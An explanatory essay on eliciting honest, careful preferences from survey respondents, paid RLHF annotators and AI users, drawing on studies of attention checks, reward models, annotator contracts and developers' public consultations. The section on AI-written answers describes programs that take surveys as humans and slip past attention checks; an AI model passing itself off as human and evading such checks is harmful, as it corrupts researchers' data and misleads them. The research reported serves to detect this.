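Clayton and colleagues found that error rates hardly depended on which options people saw. This supports using a single error rate for a whole survey, but they advise estimating a separate rate for each group being compared. In Jenke and King's data, the oldest respondents changed their answers 11 percentage points less often than the youngest, so comparing age groups without correcting for error could be misleading.

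### When there is no preference to find

The nurse's neighbor drives everywhere and has no view about the timetable, so no incentive can reveal one. Even if the council pays him to answer honestly, he can't say "I don't mind" on a form with only two boxes.

An incentive can give a respondent a new preference. If a council asks him to choose between two timetables and adds a $30 charge to one, he will sincerely oppose that one, but because of the charge. He might also form an opinion from the council's description of the timetables, in which case the result depends heavily on who wrote it.

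Asking twice won't reliably identify residents who have no preference. Suppose that 10% of residents have none and tick at random, so they change their answers half the time, while the other 90% have a preference but change their answers 20% of the time. Then 23% of residents change their answers, and nearly four out of five of them have a real preference. The council would do better to offer a "no preference" box and report how many people tick it. Some will tick it to avoid thinking, but if a third of the town doesn't mind which timetable it gets, the council should know that before it spends money on the choice.

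### Dropping people who fail

Removing careless respondents can make a result less accurate if their preferences differ from everyone else's. Suppose that 60% of residents want the late bus, and that 20% of those residents fail the attention check after a long shift, compared with 5% of other residents. If the council drops everyone who failed, measured support falls to 56%, even if every answer was accurate.

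Jenke and King recommend screening people by asking, just before the survey, how preoccupied they are with worries about things like money, health or family. About a third said "very" or "fairly." Very preoccupied people changed their answers 13 percentage points more often than people who weren't preoccupied at all, and only 6% of people answered the preoccupation question differently at the end of the survey. Although the question is a good measure of who will be inconsistent, it is a poor reason to ignore someone's view of a public service such as a bus route, since people with money worries may need it most. Jenke and King acknowledge that after screening, the results apply only to the people who remain.

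The council should choose its rule before it sees the answers, and publish the result with and without the people who failed. It should also pay everyone in full whether or not they pass, as Jenke and King do.

### Answers written by AI

Sean Westwood built an AI program that takes surveys on its own. Westwood concludes that researchers can no longer assume a coherent answer came from a human (abstract of Westwood's 2025 paper, reproduced in the DC Sociological Society's *An AI threat to online survey research?*, 2025).

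Few survey answers seem to come from such programs so far. *AI Agent Prevalence and Data Quality Across Multiple Online Sample Providers* looked for them among 5,200 respondents from ten platforms, using an automated test that had distinguished people from programs without error in a pilot. According to *AI Chatbot Integrity, AAPOR 2026 and AI Day for Federal Statistics* (2026), the study found that AI had probably completed fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses, but about 16% of those on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Two of the researchers work for the survey website Prolific, and a third used to advise it, according to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* They therefore have an interest in a reassuring result, although an outside expert called the analysis rigorous. The figures date from early 2026, and the share could rise quickly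 as such programs improve.

More often, people take a survey themselves and get a chatbot to write some of the answers. *A Penny for Your Prompts* (2026) describes the problem as especially common on websites like Mechanical Turk, which had trouble with data quality long before AI tools arrived. According to CADE's *Study finds AI-generated responses flooding research platforms*, researchers at a Max Planck Institute found that nearly half of their respondents had copied and pasted answers, though pasting isn't proof of AI. Estimates of whole surveys completed by AI measure something different from estimates of single answers written with its help, and Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), some of whom also have ties to Prolific, complain that the more alarming articles treat separate risks as one. The distinction is useful to the council because hardly anyone needs a chatbot to tick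 one of two boxes, but some people may use one to answer "Please explain why you prefer the late bus."

AI also undermines the usual checks. A program can follow an instructed-response item, wait a plausible time before it clicks, and vary its answers down a list. Jenke and King had Anthropic's model Claude simulate 1,500 people who matched their human respondents, and its answers changed much less often than the humans' did. They take this as evidence that AI had not badly contaminated their surveys, but a survey full of AI answers could also have a low change rate and look unusually reliable. With current models, a failed attention check is better evidence of a tired human than of a bot. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how researchers have sometimes mistaken failed checks for signs of bots.

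Newer checks focus on how people produce an answer. *A Penny for Your Prompts* recommends asking people whether they used AI and recording keystrokes, which can show that a long paragraph appeared without any typing. Asking people not to use AI had less effect than other measures, and blocking copy and paste led to worse data on Mechanical Turk. *An Investigation on How AI-Generated Responses Affect Software Engineering Surveys* (2025) identified 49 suspicious responses from their uniform phrasing and shallow personal details, with help from a detection program. Judging by style is riskier because some people write that way themselves.

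Unlike researchers who recruit strangers online, the council knows where its residents live, so it can mail each household a single-use code and pay little or nothing for a reply. A resident could still let a chatbot fill in the form, but nobody could make money by submitting hundreds of forms.

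## Collecting preferences from people paid to rate AI outputs

Suppose the nurse takes evening work as an annotator for a company developing a chatbot. Her screen shows a user's question, such as how to sleep after a night shift, and two answers from the chatbot. She clicks the better one, and the next pair appears. Because this is a job, the company can pay her according to how well she does it. But the company can't look up which answer she prefers, and she may never use the chatbot herself.

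### From comparisons to a training signal

In RLHF, the developer uses annotators' choices to train a *reward model*, a program that gives each answer a score. In the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the chance that a person prefers the first answer to the second is

exp(*r*₁) / [exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)]

where *r*₁ and *r*₂ are the two scores. Equal scores mean a 50% chance, a lead of one point means 73%, and a lead of 2.2 points means 90%. Training sets the scores so that the formula fits the annotators' choices as closely as possible. The developer then adjusts the chatbot until its answers score highly. In a variant called direct preference optimization, the developer adjusts the chatbot from the choices themselves, without a separate reward model.

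Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025) explain in *How Humans Help LLMs* that developers usually assume each choice is a random draw from the preferences of the whole population. This assumption doesn't account for annotators who aren't paying attention. The paper also cites estimates that more than 20% of the choices in many datasets are noise.

The damage from careless answers depends on the kind of noise they add. Suppose 90% of people prefer the first of two answers, but annotators choose at random in a fifth of the comparisons. The first answer then gets 82% of the choices, and its lead in the reward model's score falls from 2.2 points to 1.5. The reward model still ranks the answers correctly. But suppose 55% of people prefer the shorter answer, and in a fifth of the comparisons annotators carelessly choose the longer one because it looks more thorough. The shorter answer then gets only 44%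 of the choices, so the reward model learns the wrong order and the chatbot learns to be long-winded.

### What an annotator gains by taking care

If the developer pays 50 cents per comparison, the nurse earns $15 an hour if she takes two minutes to read both answers properly, and $90 an hour if she skims and clicks in 20 seconds. A flat rate per comparison rewards speed. Hourly pay removes the reward for rushing but doesn't add one for care, and if the developer sets a quota, the nurse has a reason to hurry again.

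An annotator has more reason to read the answers if a supervisor rechecks some of her work and she could lose a bonus or her job. But these checks reward her for agreeing with the supervisor. If one answer gets a drug dose wrong, the careful choice is probably also the supervisor's. If the answers differ only in tone, she does best to guess which tone the supervisor likes. If the developer instead compares her choices with those of other annotators, she does best to guess what most of them will choose.

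Annotators often have instructions to follow as well. If the guidelines tell the nurse to prefer answers that send people to a doctor, a careful choice shows how she interprets the guidelines, not necessarily what she would want for herself. That may be what the developer needs, and the guidelines make her work easier to check. But the developer shouldn't then describe the results as what people prefer.

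Apart from her pay, the nurse has little to gain from choosing carefully, because her choice is one of many thousands and will hardly change the chatbot.

### Four kinds of annotation

Paying raters more can't help if they have no preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for this before working out how to combine different people's answers. They place annotations on a spectrum from non-attitudes, which are answers given without a real opinion, to genuine preferences.

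They looked for examples in PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In 44 cases, the same person had scored the same reply from the same model twice, with scores at least 15 points apart. The researchers sorted these cases by hand:

| Type | Information about preferences | Cases | Example of one person's scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | None | 25 | 10, 50 and 100 for "Hi there! How can I help you today?" |
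| Constructed preference | Some | 14 | 87 and 54 for a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model |
| Measurement artifact | None | 4 | 47 and 1 for a reply that just repeated the user's words |
| Genuine but unsettled preference | More | 1 | 63 and 85 for a reply agreeing that no good person leads an insurrection |

A measurement artifact is a score that reflects confusion about the task or a failure to read, and the remedy is to fix the task or screen the annotators.

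Ghafouri and colleagues recommend four tests for sorting annotations in new data. The developer can repeat an item later, reword it, swap the order of the two answers, or check whether the annotator takes the same position on related items. None of these tests would reveal that two annotators understand "helpful" differently, as in the earlier example.

The table includes only people who contradicted themselves, so it doesn't show that 57% of all annotations are non-attitudes. The researchers classified each case largely by asking whether anyone could plausibly have a preference about the content, so all 18 cases of small talk became non-attitudes. The person who rated a greeting 10 and later 100 may have had no view of it, but she may also have slipped with the mouse, or liked it at the start of one conversation and found it useless in the middle of another.

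### How often annotators contradict themselves

For a broader estimate, Ghafouri and colleagues counted how often one person scored two similar items at least 15 points apart. This happened in 136 of 683 pairs (19.9%) in PRISM and 240 of 673 (35.7%) in PluriHarms, a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful various requests to an AI would be. An appendix gives a much higher figure for PRISM, 54.9%, at the same level of similarity.

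Many of these differences are not contradictions. When the researchers kept only the PRISM pairs with identical prompts and replies, 71 of the 136 dropped out. An annotator should give different scores to different replies. In about 106 of the 240 PluriHarms cases, one request was clearly worse than the other and the annotator rated it higher, as the researchers expected.

The researchers' test of wording is more convincing. PluriHarms included three pairs of requests that they considered equivalent, and 16.7% of the time an annotator's two ratings were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to "override boron control systems in a reactor" while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to raise the reactor's output by manipulating boron levels and suppressing automatic shutdown.

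Even here, one researcher decided which requests were equivalent. The annotators as a group rated the first reactor request 15 points higher than the second, so they may have seen a real difference.

### The harm labels that changed

Removing the most inconsistent annotators changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6% of requests. If this result holds, a developer's safety data could depend heavily on whose ratings the developer keeps.

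"Most inconsistent" here means half of the annotators, and the researchers used a different measure of inconsistency for this test. They grouped the PluriHarms requests into themes, such as privacy or self-harm. For each annotator they calculated

inconsistency = (variance of her ratings within a theme) / (variance expected if her ratings were grouped at random)

Ghafouri and colleagues then repeatedly drew five annotators per request and called the request harmful if most of the five rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing from the more consistent half changed the verdict on 17 requests, and drawing from the less consistent half changed it on 11. They don't say how many requests there were. If the 18.6% combines the two counts, removing the less consistent half changed only about 11% of verdicts. Removing a random half of the annotators would also change some close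 verdicts, so the effect of removing the less consistent half should be compared with that.

More seriously, this measure may not detect missing preferences at all. Suppose one annotator rates every request about weapons at about 95 and every request about privacy at about 20. Her ratings hardly vary within a theme, so her inconsistency is close to zero. Another annotator judges each request by the damage an answer could do, and finds both mild and serious requests in every theme. Her inconsistency is about 1, which Ghafouri and colleagues interpret as a sign of weak or absent preferences, although she may have thought harder than the first annotator.

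People who condemn whole themes will look consistent, and they will also give high harm ratings to the mild requests in those themes. This could also explain why the more consistent half of raters rated requests 13 points more harmful on average, which the researchers take as evidence that unstable judgments make safety data too permissive. If so, dropping the less consistent raters would make the chatbot refuse more harmless questions.

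### What inconsistency can and can't show

Someone who contradicts herself on an identical item may still have a weak preference, like some of the survey respondents who changed their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that someone who picks the same answer 75% of the time has a weak preference that is worth learning from. If she scores an answer 60 and later 78, but always ranks it above the other answer, a reward model trained on comparisons gets the same information both times.

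Inattention is a simpler explanation for many contradictions, but Ghafouri and colleagues reply that these also occurred among annotators who passed attention checks, and that the contradictions depended on the item's wording and subject. That makes pure carelessness unlikely, though people who pass a check can still lose concentration later. The researchers also found that age, education, politics and other traits hardly predicted who would be inconsistent, so a developer can't solve the problem by hiring different kinds of people.

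The general point made by Ghafouri and colleagues is better supported than their numbers. Some annotations are poor evidence of what anyone wants, and a developer that never repeats a question can't find out how many. Repeating 5% of items adds about 5% to the cost, or $250 on a $5,000 job. As Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge, nobody yet knows whether dropping or discounting inconsistent annotations produces a better reward model, so it makes sense to measure inconsistency first and test any filter before relying on it.

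### Checking annotators' work

Liu and colleagues want to use repeated items to decide what annotators earn. In their model, an annotator is careful on a share η of comparisons and chooses at random on the rest. The developer wants to estimate η.

One way is to have an expert redo some of the comparisons. If a careful annotator would choose the first answer with probability *p*, and the expert would choose it with probability *e*, they agree with probability

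½ + 2η(*p* − ½)(*e* − ½)

If a careful annotator and an expert each independently have a 95% chance of picking the better output, they agree 90.5% of the time, while an annotator who always tosses a coin agrees with the expert 50% of the time. On a close call, where the careful annotator and the expert each have only a 60% chance, they agree 52% of the time, so comparing her answers with the expert's hardly distinguishes her from someone who isn't reading.

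Liu and colleagues estimated how many checks this would take on four real preference datasets. On three of them, reaching reasonable accuracy took between 100 and 500 checks per annotator, even assuming the checker knew exactly how the population's preferences were divided. If an annotator does 1,000 comparisons a week, the developer might as well have the experts make the comparisons themselves.

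The other way is to give the annotator some comparisons twice. Her two choices match with probability

½ + η(1 − δ)/2

where δ/2 is the chance that she changes her choice even when she is careful. If δ is 0.1, a careful annotator matches herself 95% of the time, and a coin-tosser still manages 50%. Other people's tastes don't enter into it, which is why Liu and colleagues prefer this method for subjective questions.

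The developer still needs a fair number of repeats. With 20 repeats, a fully careful annotator matches on 19 on average, and one who is careful 80% of the time matches on about 17, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Careful people may also change their minds more often than this example assumes. In the political surveys described earlier, people who spent at least ten seconds on a question still changed about 22% of their repeated choices. At that rate, δ would be 0.44, and the same precision would require about four times as many repeats for an annotator who is careful 80% of the time and about nine times as many for one who is always careful.

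A third option is to mix in questions with known answers, such as a comparison between a sensible reply and one that only repeats the user's words. A careful annotator gets nearly all of these right, while someone guessing at random has only a 3% chance of getting five in a row. The weakness is that an annotator can notice that one reply is absurd, choose the other, and go back to guessing on the hard questions.

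### Turning the checks into pay

Suppose the nurse does a batch of 300 comparisons for $150. Reading carefully takes her 100 seconds longer per comparison than skimming, or just over eight hours in total. At $12 an hour, the extra time costs her $100.

The developer could make her pay depend on how often her answers match her own earlier ones. If she gets $50 for matching half the time, plus $2.22 for each percentage point above that, she can expect $150 if she is careful and $50 if she skims. The $100 difference just covers her effort, so a slightly steeper rate would make care worthwhile. The developer wouldn't have to spend more in total than it does now.

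Such a scheme, in which pay rises steadily with the match rate, is a *linear contract*. Many employers prefer a *binary contract*, in which a worker gets a fixed bonus for passing some threshold. Liu and colleagues compared both with an ideal in which the developer could see exactly how careful each annotator is. With *n* checks, the developer's loss relative to that ideal shrinks in proportion to

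- 1/*n* under a linear contract
- 1/√(*n* log *n*) under a binary contract

Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore cuts the loss to about 25% of its original size under a linear contract, but only to about 44% under a binary one. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other contract shrinks the loss faster than 1/*n*. The binary contract improves more slowly partly because a threshold gives little incentive to annotators who are far from it, whether they are almost sure of the bonus or have no hope of getting it.

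The loss arises because annotators dislike pay that depends on luck. Even if the nurse were careful throughout, her pay would typically vary by about $12 with 15 repeats in her batch, but only about $6 with 60. Better checks help too, because each one gives more information about how careful she was.

Liu and colleagues support these results with proofs and simulations. The real datasets show how close typical comparisons are, but not how paid annotators would respond to the contracts. That matters because their model assumes annotators either judge carefully and honestly or choose at random. An annotator who always picks the longer answer would make the same choice whenever a comparison was repeated, and would collect the full bonus without reading either answer. Friedman and his coauthors had a similar problem when they paid people to repeat their survey answers, since respondents seem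 to have put their effort into memorizing them.

### When the question is one of taste

For matters of taste, a bonus for consistency can even reward people for replacing a weak but real preference with an artificial one. Suppose the nurse compares a cheerful answer with a plain one on two different days, and each day has a 60% chance of preferring the cheerful one. If she answers sincerely, her two choices will match 52% of the time (0.6² + 0.4²), barely more often than if she tossed a coin. If she follows a rule instead, such as always choosing the shorter answer, they will match every time.

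| Payment | What it rewards when one answer is clearly better | What it rewards when the choice is a matter of taste |
|---|---|---|
| Flat rate per comparison | Speed | Speed |
| Hourly pay | Neither speed nor care | Neither speed nor care |
| Bonus for matching an expert | Care | Guessing the expert's taste |
| Bonus for matching other annotators | Mostly care | Guessing the most popular taste |
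| Bonus on known-answer questions | Care, at least on easy questions | Nothing, because no answer is known |
| Bonus for repeating one's own choices | Care, or following a simple rule | Following a simple rule |

Peer prediction, which also pays people by comparing their answers with others', can in theory reward honesty about taste, but it has the drawbacks described earlier.

A developer could let annotators say that two answers are about equally good, so that people with weak preferences don't have to invent a rule for choosing. But it shouldn't pay them for repeating that choice, or they will make it every time. For questions of taste, it is probably best to pay by the hour without a tight quota and to include a few known-answer questions to catch people who aren't reading. The developer can also repeat some questions to measure how reliable the data are, as long as little of the annotators'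 pay depends on the results.

### Annotators who want to steer the chatbot

Suppose the nurse has seen patients follow bad advice from chatbots and wants the new one to be as cautious as possible. She then has a reason to read the answers, but also a reason to misreport her preferences.

Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, study annotators like her. They call a training method *strategyproof* if no annotator can expect a better result by answering according to false preferences, whatever the other annotators do. In symbols, for every annotator,

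*U*(truth, others' answers) ≥ *U*(any false preferences, others' answers)

where *U* is how much she expects to like the trained chatbot, judged by her real preferences. A yes-or-no vote with a compulsory charge has the same property.

An example from a proof shows how RLHF can give raters a reason to misreport their preferences. A nurse cares only about a chatbot's caution, and a colleague cares only about its friendliness. The developer must choose between style A, which scores ½ on both qualities, and style B, which scores ¾ on caution and zero on friendliness. The developer picks the style with the higher total value. If both raters answer truthfully, that is style A, although the nurse prefers style B.

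| | Style A | Style B |
|---|---|---|
| Nurse's real value | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Colleague's real value | 0.50 | 0 |
| Total if both are honest | **1.00** | 0.75 |
| Nurse's value if she pretends to dislike friendliness | 0 | 0.75 |
| Total if she pretends | 0.50 | **0.75** |

If the nurse and her colleague both answer honestly, the developer chooses style A. But if the nurse marks down friendly answers as though she disliked friendliness as much as she likes caution, the developer chooses style B. She then gains 0.25 and her colleague loses 0.50.

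In the worst case, a single annotator can do far more damage when there are more annotators. She might pretend to love a feature nobody cares about, such as exclamation marks, because it happens to appear alongside the behavior she slightly prefers. If the developer believes her scores, it may choose a chatbot that is nearly worthless to everyone else.

No training method solves this completely. Kleine Buening and colleagues use the Gibbard-Satterthwaite theorem to prove that with *k* annotators, any strategyproof method can end up with only 1/*k* of the total value of the best chatbot. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favorite style, which they value at 1, and all ten like an eleventh style almost as much. The eleventh is worth nearly 10 in total. A method that always follows one annotator is strategyproof, but it picks her favorite, which may be worth only 1 in total. This is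 a worst case, and real annotators probably disagree much less.

### What the median protects and what it costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a compromise. The developer uses each person's comparisons to estimate how much she values each quality, then takes the median across people instead of the average. Because the estimates are uncertain, the developer picks the behavior that does best under the least favorable values consistent with the data.

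Exaggerating can shift the average much more than the median. Suppose five annotators value friendliness at −1, 0.2, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. The average is 0.24 and the median is 0.5. If the first annotator claims −10, the average drops to −1.56 and the chatbot becomes unfriendly, but the median is still 0.5.

This works only if the developer can adjust each quality separately, which it couldn't in the example with two styles. Even then, the method is only approximately strategyproof, because errors in the estimates can let an annotator gain by lying. The most she can gain shrinks in proportion to 1/√*n*, where *n* is now the number of comparisons she makes, so four times as many comparisons halve it. The comparisons also have to cover the full range of the chatbot's possible behavior, including bad behavior that a liar might try to bring about.

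For *d* qualities, the guaranteed limit on how far the chatbot falls short of the best one is roughly proportional to

√(*d*/*k*) + *k*√(*d*/*n*)

The first term is the loss from using a median, and it shrinks as the developer hires more annotators. The second comes from estimation error and grows with the number of annotators. If the developer doubles their number, each has to make four times as many comparisons to keep the second term the same, or eight times as many in total. These are upper limits, and the actual loss may be much smaller.

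The first term is too optimistic. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue that the median gets close to the average when there are many annotators. That is true if people's values are spread evenly around the average, but not if a minority feels strongly. Using the median discourages exaggeration, but it also gives no extra weight to strong preferences that are real. Suppose 70% of annotators slightly dislike friendliness (−0.1) and 30% love it (0.9). The average is 0.2, so a friendly chatbot is better overall, but the median is −0.1 however many people the developer hires.

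Other researchers have designed payments that make honest feedback worthwhile, but Kleine Buening and colleagues consider payments often impractical. The usual checks, repeated questions and questions with known answers, don't help either, because a rater who marks down friendly answers every time can pass both.

For a developer with thousands of annotators who mainly want to be paid, carelessness is probably a more urgent problem than misreporting. Misreporting is a greater concern when the developer asks people who will use the chatbot themselves, because they have more to gain from changing it. In either case, the developer can limit how many comparisons each person makes and assign them at random, so that nobody can concentrate on the subject they most want to influence.

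## Asking the people an AI system is meant to serve

A nurse who is paid to rate chatbot answers may never use the chatbot. But when she asks an AI assistant to book her a flight, she is the assistant's principal, the person it acts for. She has to take the flight it books, so she bears the consequences of a careless instruction.

Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, give the example of a traveler who asks for the cheapest flight from Melbourne to Washington and gets one with an extremely long layover. Suppose avoiding the layover is worth $100 to her, and adding "no stops longer than three hours" takes 40 seconds, or about 13 cents' worth of her time. Unlike one answer in a national survey, her instruction almost certainly determines the outcome, so it is well worth adding.

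A user has little reason to mislead her own AI assistant, because nobody else has a say in what it does for her. She might still exaggerate if she thinks it ignores half of what she writes.

A user has less reason to take care when she clicks a thumbs-down button under a chatbot's bad answer. The developer may use the click to improve the chatbot for everyone, but that won't improve the answer she already received.

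### Choosing instead of describing

Even people with a good reason to be clear may find it hard to describe what they want. To test this, Ellis and Huang recruited American adults through Prolific between February and April 2026 and analyzed results from 267 of them.

Participants first chose between two lotteries in each of 13 pairs, such as a guaranteed sum and a chance of a larger one. With those choices still on the screen, they wrote a prompt telling an AI agent how to choose for them. They then made their own choices in 13 similar new pairs. The researchers gave one AI agent the first 13 choices and another the prompt, and counted how many of the new choices each agent predicted correctly. Both agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

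Everyone got $5 for finishing, plus a bonus from one lottery. To pick it, the researchers drew one of four sets of decisions at random:

- the participant's own new choices
- the decisions of the agent with the earlier choices
- the decisions of the agent with the prompt
- the decisions of whichever agent the participant had said she would rather use

Participants' earnings therefore depended on their prompts. They didn't know that the researchers would compare their new choices with the agents' predictions, so they had no reason to make the two match.

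| Information given to the AI agent | New choices it predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| None | 65% |
| The participant's choices in two easy pairs | 68% |
| The participant's prompt | 71% |
| A prompt that an AI wrote from the 13 choices | 73% |
| All 13 choices | 74% |

The advantage of choices over prompts is statistically significant (*p* < 0.001), but it amounts to less than half a choice out of 13. An agent that knew nothing about the person could already predict 65% correctly. The prompt added six percentage points to that and the choices added nine, so the advantage looks larger when measured against this baseline.

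Two choices were enough to do as well as everything the participant had written in the prompt, provided they came from the hard pairs or from pairs designed to detect departures from standard economic theory. Choices from the easy pairs revealed little, because one lottery was clearly better and nearly everyone took it.

The design probably favored choices somewhat, because the new lotteries closely resembled the old ones. A written rule might do better when an assistant has no examples of the user making that kind of decision.

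### Why trying harder may not be enough

Ellis and Huang attribute most of the gap to the difficulty of putting preferences into words. Their best evidence is that AI-written prompts did about as well as the choices themselves. So a written prompt can contain the necessary information, but the participants didn't write prompts like that. Theirs averaged 239 characters, compared with 1,546 for the AI's.

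People with complicated preferences had the most trouble. Many people, for example, would take a certain $30 over an 80% chance of $40, but would also take a 20% chance of $40 over a 25% chance of $30. The second pair is the first with both chances divided by four, so standard theory predicts the same choice in both. The experiment could detect up to four such reversals per person. Each reversal was associated with a drop in accuracy of 4.1 points for the agent given the prompt, but only 2.6 points for the agent given the choices. Among people with no reversals, the two agents were about equally accurate.

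A person who reverses in this way treats certainty as special, perhaps without knowing it. She can still choose between two lotteries, but to write a good prompt she would have to notice the pattern, state it as a rule and foresee the exceptions. Money can make her look harder for the rule, but it can't help if she doesn't find it, just as paying people for the correct unemployment rate can't help if they don't know it.

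Lack of effort may explain part of the gap, though. Suppose that getting the wrong lottery costs a participant $2 on average. A prompt as good as the AI's would have prevented two more mistakes in every 100 decisions, and there was a one in four chance that the researchers would use the prompt agent's set. The better prompt would then have been worth one cent to her, or two cents if she had also chosen that agent as her favorite. The gap was also smaller among patient people and those comfortable with AI, which Ellis and Huang think may reflect either ability or willingness to write a good prompt. They didn't vary the size of the bonus, so nobody knows how much of the gap a larger one would close.

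Choices produced the more accurate agent for 46% of participants, prompts did for 28%, and the two tied for the rest. Participants were poor judges of which agent was more accurate for them. Excluding ties, 56% chose the more accurate one, which is not significantly better than chance.

A developer can therefore combine the two methods instead of asking users which they prefer. Suppose the nurse tells her assistant, "Turn down extra shifts unless they pay well." The assistant could show her a few past requests and ask what she would have done. She might accept a shift at ordinary pay because a colleague's child was ill, an exception she hadn't thought to mention. The assistant should choose requests that sensible people would answer differently, since easy cases would reveal little.

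Sometimes the instruction and the choices will conflict. When Ellis and Huang gave an agent both, Claude followed the instruction in 67% of conflicts and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 in 49%. Neither source is always right. If the nurse keeps accepting shifts late at night and regretting it in the morning, her written rule is probably the better guide, but it would be safer for the assistant to point out the conflict and ask her.

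### What developers have told the public

The nurse can instruct her own assistant, but she can't decide how it behaves for everyone else. Some developers consult the public about that, but she would be one of a thousand or more participants and would have to trust the company to use her answers. In a survey of nearly 52,000 Americans in late 2025, Anthropic (2026) found that only 15% trust AI companies to make decisions about how AI is developed and used, the lowest figure for any institution in the survey. This is only a rough sign of how many people would doubt that their answers count, because people can distrust a company's decisions and still think it reads its surveys.

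In 2023 Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, an organization that runs public consultations on AI, asked about 1,000 American adults to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!" *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) reports that the organizers told participants the process would produce rules for training an AI chatbot, and that the researchers wanted their AI to behave in line with the public's values. This gave participants a definite outcome to influence, which many surveys don't offer.

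Participants voted "agree," "disagree" or "pass" on statements such as "The AI should not say racist or sexist things." After 30 votes they could add their own statements. They cast 38,252 votes, or about 38 each (the organizers give an average of 34), so most people probably stopped soon after the required 30. They also submitted 1,127 statements. Moderators removed duplicates, nonsense and proposals that couldn't be carried out through training, which left 275.

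The organizers found two groups of people with different opinions and scored each statement by multiplying the shares who agreed:

score = (share agreeing in group A) × (share agreeing in group B)

A statement needed a score of about 0.723 to be included. The score multiplied the levels of support in the two groups, so 95% in one and 60% in the other gave 0.57, and either group could block a statement that the other strongly supported. The cutoff came from the decision to stop at 95 ideas, the number in Anthropic's list of principles. Because the number of places was fixed, agreeing with one statement could push out another, so a participant who knew how statements were selected might have done best to agree only with her favorites. This breaks one of the conditions under which a series of yes-or-no questions rewards truthful answers, although few participants are likely to have thought about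 it.

In pilots, the organizers received careless statements that were off-topic or nonsensical, so they admitted only people who had recently read about generative AI and discussed it with family or friends. This screening excluded many people with nothing to say, but it also excluded people whom chatbots will affect but who haven't thought about them yet.

About half of the ideas in the public's list matched Anthropic's, but the public put more weight on objectivity and accessibility. Anthropic then trained two small research models that differed only in whether they used the public's rules or Anthropic's. The model with the public's rules showed less social bias in a standard test and did about as well as the other at mathematics and language. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why the landing was real, while the other model refused to answer.

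The immediate result of the votes was an experiment, though a participant could reasonably have expected her votes to shape the chatbot that customers use. Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports that Claude still relied at the time on principles that employees had put together. In January 2026, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic was moving away from simple lists of principles, like the one the public had produced, and toward explaining the reasons behind the principles (Nolan, 2026).

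OpenAI's consultation led more directly to changes in a working document, the Model Spec, which sets out how the company wants its models to behave. *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries responded to issues the Spec covers. Participants saw between 5 and 20 requests to a chatbot, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their rankings. They didn't have to read the Spec or write policy, which suits people who can recognize what they prefer when they see it.

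OpenAI also had an AI model rank the answers according to the Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. OpenAI acknowledges that this agreement may partly reflect the model's earlier training on human preferences rather than the Spec. Most disagreements were about political, sexual or graphic content, or criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers turned the disagreements into proposals for an internal review, which adopted some, postponed others, and rejected the rest as impractical or contrary to OpenAI's principles. OpenAI didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

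The two companies describe how they processed the answers in far more detail than how they motivated people to give them. Neither company reports what participants earned. Huang and colleagues report a wage of at least $15.50 an hour, but only for the workers who later compared the models. OpenAI doesn't report what it told participants about how it would use their answers, so it is hard to judge whether they had a reason to take care.

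The OpenAI participants also rated and wrote criteria for good answers, and some took very little care. Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *CoVal*, had to remove entries such as "+1" and "I like this." They note that people differ in how well they can say what they want and in how much effort they make. In a follow-up study, scores from the remaining criteria correctly predicted a person's choice between two new answers a little over 60% of the time, and matched the crowd's average ranking on about 75% of pairs. This difference is partly because individuals disagree with the crowd.

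The rating scale ran from −10 to 10, and the scores used the average rating, so someone who wanted more influence could have answered with only tens. Hitzig and colleagues intend the scores mainly for research and for diagnosing how models behave, which gives people less reason to exaggerate than if the scores determined what a chatbot would do.

### Discussions and interviews

Newer consultations give people more help working out what they think. In November 2025, Meta and five other companies, including Microsoft and PayPal, consulted 503 people in India and the United States about AI agents (Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* lists the partners). The Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab's *Industry-Wide Deliberative Forum Invites Public to Weigh In* announced that participants would advise on policy and product decisions and the findings would be public. Publishing the findings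 lets outsiders check what participants said, but it doesn't commit a company to act on them.

At another Meta forum that year, about AI wearables, small groups discussed policy proposals and then questioned panels of competing experts, according to the Stanford Deliberative Democracy Lab (2026). People who arrive with no view can form one this way. But the results describe what people would want after a discussion that most users will never have, and they depend on which experts the organizers invite.

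In December 2025 Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude account to be interviewed by a version of Claude. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports that 80,508 people took part. Anthropic told participants beforehand that it would use their answers for research and might publish them without identifying details. It says the results inform how it builds Claude, but it didn't tie them to a particular decision. Economic theory therefore predicts little about how carefully people would answer, and curiosity or a wish to be heard must have motivated many of them.

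The interviewer's follow-up questions may have helped people state preferences they had trouble putting into words. Many began by talking about productivity, but when asked what they hoped it would make possible, they mentioned other wishes, such as spending more time with family. Such questions can also prompt people to give a nobler reason than the real one, and the interviews offer no way to tell which happened.

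### A survey about an assistant's memory

Suppose a developer has to decide whether its assistant should remember past conversations by default, and wants answers from 1,000 users. The developer invites a random sample of users through their accounts, so nobody can answer twice.

Before writing the question, the developer should commit to a decision rule. If more people choose "on" than "off," memory will be on by default, and otherwise it will be off. There are only two outcomes, and choosing "on" can never make "on" less likely, so nobody gains by giving a false answer. This holds only if the developer uses the answers for nothing else. If users suspect that the developer will start charging for memory if it proves popular, those who want it have a reason to say "off."

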